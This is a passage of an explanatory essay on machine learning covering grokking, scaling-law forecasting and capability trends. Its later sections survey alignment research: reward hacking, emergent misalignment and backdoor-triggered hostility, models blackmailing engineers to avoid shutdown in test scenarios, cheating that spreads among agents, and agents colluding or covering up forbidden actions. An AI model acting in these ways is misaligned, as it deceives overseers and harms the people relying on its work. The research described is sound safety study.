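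This rules out any general explanation of grokking that relies on something only neural networks have. Weight decay may explain the timing in Nanda's transformer, but a recursive feature machine solves for a new model in each round, so it has no memorised answers for weight decay to remove. The result also counts against the view that all such jumps come from the choice of scoring method, because a continuous loss stayed flat and then fell. The evidence was less clear when the researchers varied the amount of training data instead of the number of rounds. Accuracy rose sharply when they trained on about 25% of the table, but the test loss improved gradually.

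An ordinary kernel machine with its usual features would have stayed near zero, where the first round left it. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that sudden learning in modular arithmetic comes entirely from feature learning. However, the recursive feature machine is an unusual kernel machine because its inventors based it on a theory of how neural networks learn features, so it is less surprising that it behaves like a neural network. The experiment shows that feature learning can produce sudden learning outside a neural network, but not that boosted trees or logistic regression will also learn suddenly.

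### Delays without feature learning

Grokking can also occur without feature learning. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, reported it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and found that adding irrelevant information to the inputs could cause it. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Their model has fixed features and more coefficients than training cases, and learns by gradient descent with weight decay.

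A bank could run into the same effect. Suppose its table has a column for borrowers who live abroad, but nobody in the training data does, and living abroad doesn't affect the risk of default. If the coefficient for that column starts at 1, fitting the training data won't correct it, because the column is always zero there. The other coefficients may fit the data within a few hundred steps, but this one shrinks only through weight decay. At 0.01% per step, it takes about 23,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.1. Until then, predictions for applicants abroad are badly wrong. Halving the weight decay doubles the number of steps, a relationship that Xu and colleagues proved for the general case.

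In this example, the coefficient and the error both shrink smoothly. But if the bank counts a prediction as correct when it is within 0.1 of the true value, the model's accuracy on applicants abroad could jump from 0% to 100% around step 23,000. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found the same thing in their linear models. They call the jump an artefact of how accuracy is defined, and say it doesn't mark a move from memorising to understanding.

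Fixed features behave differently on modular arithmetic. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained a linear model on subtraction with a modulus of 97, using a fixed set of waves as inputs. With 1,089 waves, the model got every unseen case right, with no delay. With 4,225, it never got more than about 18.5% right, although the larger set also contained the wave it needed. They tried only one strength of weight decay, and expect a delay to return as weight decay approaches zero.

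With that reservation, the experiments on modular arithmetic together show that a model given a small set of suitable features succeeds immediately, while one that has to form them succeeds late and suddenly. In that setting, sudden learning depends more on feature learning than on using a neural network. Grokking in linear models has a different cause and can result from how the model is scored.

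### Adjusting the delay and foreseeing it

Developers have a good deal of control over grokking in small models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like Power's. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can trigger grokking at any point in training. The learning rates that triggered it also made the network's features change faster.

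Predicting when a jump will come is harder. Nanda and colleagues had to find the five frequencies in the finished network before they could look for them in earlier versions, and they had no general way to predict when the change would happen. One of Mallinar's two measures compares *M* with its final version, so researchers can calculate it only after the run ends. The other requires knowing only that stripes will appear, so someone who had studied one modulus could use it to follow a run with a different modulus.

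Even that knowledge may not be enough. For multiplication, *M* shows no visible pattern until someone puts the numbers in the right order. With a modulus of 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so 3 × 4 is 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, which is 2. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the stripes appear once the rows and columns are in order of exponent. Mathematicians have known this for centuries, but for most of what a language model learns, nobody has a comparable fact from which to work out what the finished structure should look like. A developer who stopped Mallinar's run after seven rounds and had only the usual scores would have seen a perfect fit to the training data and almost no correct answers on the test. They would probably have given up on a model that was a few rounds away from getting everything right.

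## How far a model's abilities can be predicted before it is built

Large training runs are expensive, so developers try to forecast the result from small ones. They can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but its abilities are much harder to forecast, and in recent years most people who tried guessed too low.

### A formula for the loss

The usual *scaling law* gives a language model's loss after pretraining as

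*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Developers estimate the five constants by fitting the formula to small training runs.

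Suppose the fit gives *L* = 1.7 + 400/*N*^(1/3) + 900/*D*^(1/3). These constants are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 billion | 1 | 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.40 |
| 8 billion | 27 billion | 8 | 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.20 |
| 8 billion | 216 billion | 64 | 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 2.05 |
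| 64 billion | 1,728 billion | 4,096 | 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.075 = 1.875 |

With only 27 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.0. Making both the model and the data eight times larger halves the gap to the floor. A developer who had fitted the constants to small models could therefore calculate the loss in the last row before building that model.

Getting the constants right is difficult. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) how the two most influential studies contradicted each other. In the first, from 2020, researchers concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers then trained GPT-3 and other early models on too little text. In the second, from 2022, researchers concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details of method, such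 as whether to count embeddings as parameters.

### Why small experiments mislead

The detail that matters most is tuning. Before each run, a developer has to choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the size of the training steps and how quickly it shrinks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size:

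- With 4 combinations, there was no visible scaling law.
- With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one.
- With 64, the law was clear but gave poor forecasts.
- With 256, it was accurate.

Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, and at 134 million 28.1% did. If a developer tries four combinations at each size, the chance of finding at least one good one is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The small models will then often perform worse than they could with better settings, which distorts the curve. Fortunately, small models take little compute to train. One run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

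Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from the data, mainly because the floor is hard to estimate from small runs. In the table, the loss falls from 2.40 to 2.05 when both parameters and data grow eightfold. These two results fit a floor of 1.7 if the gap to the floor halves with each eightfold increase, but they fit a floor of 1.5 equally well if the gap shrinks by 39%. The forecasts for the next eightfold increase are close, at 1.875 and 1.84, but the difference between them approaches 0.2 as scale continues to grow.

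Lourie, Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer. One did worse at the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated the curves with a separate floor for each version, it eventually overtook the other, but when they assumed a common floor, it stayed behind.

### Why a predictable loss doesn't make abilities predictable

Because the pretraining loss is an average, very different models can have the same loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. So does a model that gives the right token 100% on half of the text and 25% on the other half. On a task that involves only the half it predicts perfectly, the second model makes no mistakes, while the first is unreliable.

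A falling loss also doesn't reveal when a score that has stayed at chance will start to climb.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often scores follow the loss in practice. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

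The 39% comes from one set of experiments and could be quite different in another. For ten of the tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the results with those of a second study. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular curve in the first study and a clean one in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments, and better methods might remove it.

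The text used to measure the loss matters too. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. When the researchers measured the loss on code instead, the second group seemed to improve sooner.

### Same data, same loss, similar abilities

Loss is a much better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss of more than 6,000 saved copies of models on ordinary text with their loss on the correct answers to nine tests. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size or hyperparameters. This held even for Mamba, a kind of network that differs substantially from a transformer. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way.

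The two models in the example with a loss of 0.69 were therefore probably trained on different text. Models trained on the same text tend to get better at the same things in the same order, so a developer can compare two designs by checking which reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing what abilities come with that loss. But the first model to reach a new loss has no predecessor to compare it with, so its abilities may still be surprising.

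This evidence is limited. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which can improve while a model's accuracy stays at chance. In one case the curve fitted well although the model never scored above chance on the test. Their main results average over all nine tests, which could hide differences between individual tests. Random variation in training can also make models with the same data and size perform differently, as it did with Zhao and colleagues' small transformers.

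### Newer ways to forecast scores

Small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend, so forecasts for larger models can be very wrong. For example, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the small models part of a worked solution. With half of its words visible, models that had been near zero on a test of school mathematics began to score above 7%. The researchers then fit a single S-shaped curve to all the results. Leaving aside its upper and lower limits, it is

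accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)),

where *C* is the logarithm of the model's scale and *H* is the amount of help. This is the formula of logistic regression with two inputs. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for a large model working alone.

Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The most ambitious forecast used a stronger model to help select the small models' words. It was for a model with 1,000 times as much training computation, and it came within 3 points of that model's actual score of 25.9%. Because results varied by chance, forecasts of this kind missed by 10.2 points on average with only the original runs, but by 3.3 with several random seeds at most model sizes. The method also needs a test with worked solutions, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has written a test for.

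*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 other training runs. The network forecasts the scores for the rest of a new run from the model's scores during the first 20% of training and the probability the model assigns to the right token at each of 256,000 places in a text. These probabilities let the network distinguish models that have the same average loss.

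Across 66 tasks, these forecasts missed by 1.99 percentage points on average. A standard S-shaped curve missed by 3.56, even though the researchers supplied the future loss. The forecast error was about 0.5 points on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending to a passage, but 5.3 on BoolQ, where guessing the average score from earlier runs would have missed by 7.0. The method needs the first fifth of a run's results, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start the run.

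### What developers add after the forecast

A scaling law for pretraining covers only the base model, and the effect of further training depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of models, most of which had been trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of models would not exceed. Base models were already close to this ceiling on a test of specialist knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics and following instructions.

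The researchers fitted the ceiling to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models at or below it stayed within two points of 98%. A two-point error is large here, because at 96% twice as many models score above the ceiling as should. Over all six tests the average error was 2.2 points, compared with only 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored computation. The check also left out newer models that were larger or smaller than all the older ones, so it didn't test forecasting at larger scale.

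In mathematics, newer models kept outperforming older ones that had used the same amount of pretraining computation, because developers had found better ways to train them. A forecast based on computation alone would have been too low, however well its curve fitted the earlier results.

New ways of using a finished model can raise its scores too. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Developers can also let a model reason for longer, or give it tools and let it work through a task in many steps. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, and developers may introduce many of them months after the model is finished.

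### Single tasks and overall trends

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task, because sudden gains on individual tasks largely average out. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's *time horizon* is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may complete them much faster than a person.

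*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour in March 2025. At that rate it would have reached seven or eight hours by November 2026. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon kept doubling, as the 2025 trend implied, but about twice as fast.

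Part of the reason may be that AI now helps to build AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The original trend was based on years when this kind of feedback was nearly absent.

The horizon is also a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding about half the time on each. Measurements for individual models can be very uncertain too. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*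 (2026) notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Outside tests with checkable answers, progress looks slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is a fast improvement, but on METR's tests the best public models succeed about as often on tasks several times as long. OpenAI's completion rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

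In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. The trend is good evidence about well-defined software tasks but weaker evidence about jobs where people must decide what counts as success.

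### The record of forecasters

Forecasters have nevertheless mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, were furthest off. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

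In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

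Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. He also misjudged how scores grow from a low starting point. Suppose a model family starts at 2% on a test, and its odds of a correct answer double every three months. After two years the score will be 84%, but the first doubling adds less than two points, so extending that gain in a straight line would give a forecast of only about 17%.

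A single unexpected speed-up could explain most of these misses, so they aren't independent. Not all the forecasts were too low. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

### Models that do one job

The bank has an easier problem, because its loan model does only one job and takes seconds to train. It can build the model first and then test it. If the model is right about 85% of 1,000 held-back loans, the margin of error is

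1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) ≈ 0.022,

so its accuracy on similar loans is very likely between 83% and 87%. The formula works equally well for a neural network that does the same job. For a language model, a developer would need a separate set of test cases for each of the thousands of things people might ask it to do.

For some simple models, theory even provides a scaling law. If the true relationship is linear, with random noise of variance *σ*², a linear regression with *m* coefficients and a much larger number *n* of training cases has an expected squared error on new cases of about

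*σ*² + *σ*²*m*/*n*.

The error is again the sum of a floor and a term that shrinks with more data. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 cases, the error is about 1% above the floor, which we can calculate without training a model.

All these estimates assume that the future resembles the past. Suppose the bank's model is right about 90% of applicants with a salary and 70% of the self-employed. If 80% of the held-back cases have a salary, the model scores 86%. If the bank then advertises to the self-employed and they become 80% of applicants, accuracy drops to 74%. The bank could have calculated this in advance from the two rates. But if a recession costs many salaried borrowers their jobs, the 90% itself will change, and the bank can't tell from earlier loans by how much. Forecasts for language models also get worse when the models differ from earlier ones. When Hu and colleagues applied the standard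 S-shaped curve to model families with different training data, sizes and designs, its error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models.

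## Unintended behaviour and the limits of control

A model that can write secure code may still write insecure code. Ability tests measure what a model can do when asked, but a bank that uses a model to answer customers also needs to know what the model tends to do. *Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend, and *misalignment* means behaviour that departs from those intentions in harmful ways.

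### What training leaves open

Training scores a model's outputs on the cases it covers, and any internal procedure that scores well on those cases is sufficient. The two lamp networks gave the right output for every switch but different outputs for dimmers. Language models that score equally well in training can likewise behave differently in situations it didn't cover.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, each graded by an automatic test, and 20 of the tests are faulty and reject correct code. A model that always writes correct code scores 98%, while one that writes whatever the tests accept scores 100%. The two are indistinguishable on the 980 tasks with sound tests, but on the other 20 the model that writes incorrect code scores higher. Getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading is called *reward hacking*.

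Penalties reduce cheating only to the extent that the developer can detect it. Suppose an undetected cheat scores 1 point, a detected cheat loses 1 point, and an honest failure scores 0. If the developer catches 90% of crude cheats, a crude cheat scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and training removes it. If the developer catches only 20% of subtle cheats, a subtle cheat scores 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 on average, and training strengthens it. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that penalised models already sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

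Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that models fine-tuned on the same examples can generalise differently depending on their earlier training. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, they started with two identical models and trained one on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. They then fine-tuned both on the same statements of these preferences, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The first model then leaned towards pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. The cheese statements fit both sets of values, so the earlier documents determined how each model generalised.

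Developers can't test a model in every possible environment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this and says that how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful.

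### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, describes a well-known example of training that changed a model more than intended. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The answers didn't mention the holes, and the data contained nothing about ethics or politics.

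The team then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what someone who felt bored might try. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile. In some, it recommended dangerous drug doses, and in others it said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

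*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise in controls that used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. In the educational control, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the answers were the same as in the original experiment. The code alone therefore can't explain the result, and it also mattered whether the answer deceived the user.

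As another control, Betley's team trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them, but it gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model therefore differed from one that had merely stopped refusing. The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. This version gave hostile answers to unrelated questions almost only when the marker was present, so it would have seemed normal to someone who tested it without the marker.

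The effect varied widely between models. Among open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed it most clearly, but only at a rate of about 5% on the main questions. The smaller GPT-4o-mini barely showed it.

Later researchers got higher rates with other data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice. Every wrong-advice dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously absurd advice, such as never to see a doctor. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after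 training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The rate varied widely across the 44 questions and was highest for those about safety and harm.

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because each team chooses its own questions and its own cut-off for a misaligned answer, and usually has another language model grade the answers. But the models do differ. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller models don't reliably develop it. OLMo 3 7B doesn't fit that suggestion well. The training data probably matter at least as much as size.

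*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow training, but the effect was very sensitive to minor features of the data. A small number of good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length between the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These results undermine early claims about how easily the misalignment can be reversed, but not the finding that narrow training can cause it.

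### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a model pretrained to predict text from the web learns to infer what kind of person is writing, because someone who gives malicious advice in one paragraph is likely to do so in the next. Training on deceptive code can then lower the loss either by teaching the model the specific habit of writing insecure Python or by making its output more like that of a malicious author in general.

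A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second might win. Suppose 1% of authors are malicious and write insecure code 80% of the time, while the rest do so 10% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by eight. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after three insecure answers they are 512 to 99, a probability of about 84%. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, however, both kinds of author would supply it, so the odds don't change. This matches the result of the educational control. The calculation is only an analogy for the mechanism, because gradient descent doesn't literally carry it out.

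Better evidence comes from inside the models. The OpenAI study found a "toxic persona" feature, an internal pattern that helps control the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful training. The training had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Artificially raising single features in normal models made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. These interventions changed behaviour in both directions, so the features had some causal role, although researchers dispute the labels given to such features.

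Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If the features came from such stories, the developers who added the insecure code supplied only a small part of what the model learned from it.

The persona account is incomplete. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect, and the account does not predict which of two similar models will be affected.

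### Remedies, and remedies that hide the problem

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's servers often can't inspect it partway through. For them, smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

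This works only if someone knows to look for the problem during training. Other remedies change the training data. A developer can mix harmless examples with the bad ones, or train the model afterwards on helpful and honest answers. A third method, *inoculation prompting*, uses training prompts that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to produce it when not asked.

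*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested all three remedies and found that each could appear to succeed while the misalignment remained in some contexts. Models behaved well under ordinary test questions but badly when the prompt resembled the original harmful data, as Betley's model had when its marker was present. The remedies lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour. But if one conversation in 1,000 has the wrong context, and the model misbehaves in 40% of those, a test of 1,000 typical conversations has a 67% chance of finding no misbehaviour. At a million conversations a day, the model would misbehave in about 400.

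### How far good training carries

If the effects of a small amount of bad training can spread so far, those of good training might too. Owain Evans, one of Betley's coauthors, raises this possibility in an interview summarised by Qureshi and calls it "emergent alignment". The evidence is mixed, and some of the best evidence on each side comes from the same company.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The team concluded that the safety training had been too narrow, because nearly all of it consisted of chats, while the failures occurred when a model was working as an agent with tools. They think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about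 how an AI in such a story behaves. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took a harmful action in three sets of scenarios:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
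| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons spelled out | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the tests, hardly helped. The last row is even more surprising because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, without any tools. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

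Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on scenarios close to the tests can lower the measured rate without much wider benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had been trained on scenarios like the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the newer kinds of training. In that respect the narrow method was harmful, because it removed a warning sign and left much of the problem.

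Other indirect methods worked too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Li and colleagues got similar results on open models with documents that explain a model's intended values. The Decoder reports that harmful actions in shutdown scenarios fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. Li's team hadn't checked whether these gains would survive reinforcement learning, but the gains in Kutasov's experiments did.

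Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

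The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team tried many datasets, several of which transferred badly, and reported which ones worked. Their results show that broad transfer is possible, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. Neither account lets developers predict which dataset will transfer, so they have to train the model and measure the result, as they do with abilities.

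Failures that can already be measured can be quite quick to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each training attempt took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public tests. Evans gives an example of a problem without an existing test. When a user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst, but it didn't do this when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. To notice this, someone had to think of varying the company's name.

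### Cheating that spreads among agents

All this concerns models on their own. Companies increasingly run many agents together, and a model's behaviour can depend on what the others do.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and invited agents to report impossible tasks. Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule against tailoring.

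In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. The record was empty in the first round, but 33% of agents still cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

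Once an accepted cheat was in view, 94% of agents cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. A further experiment planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models may rank differently in other settings, as Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

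Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat gives agents permission to copy it or simply shows them a method that succeeds. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but copying remained common. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Rejecting bad work therefore protects a team less than one would expect if everyone can still read it.

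The models' parameters stayed fixed, so this is a form of in-context learning, and the effect weakened without the original context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Without warnings from honest agents, cheating among the other 191 rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The planted cheater did not cause all of it, since 11% is about 21 agents and the cheater had only six neighbours. Watching honest teammates fail also raised cheating somewhat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread also depends heavily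 on the task.

Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12%. They were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

These problems were artificial and each contained a deliberate fault, but agents have also coordinated when no one had planted a fault. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

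### Pricing programs with no neural network

Much simpler programs can also settle on behaviour that nobody asked for. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a study of simulated firms whose prices were set by *Q-learning*. This is a form of reinforcement learning that can run on a plain table of numbers. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each action, and each entry *Q* estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each action, the program updates one entry:

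new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*),

where *α* sets the size of the correction and *δ*, slightly below 1, makes later profits count a little less than immediate ones.

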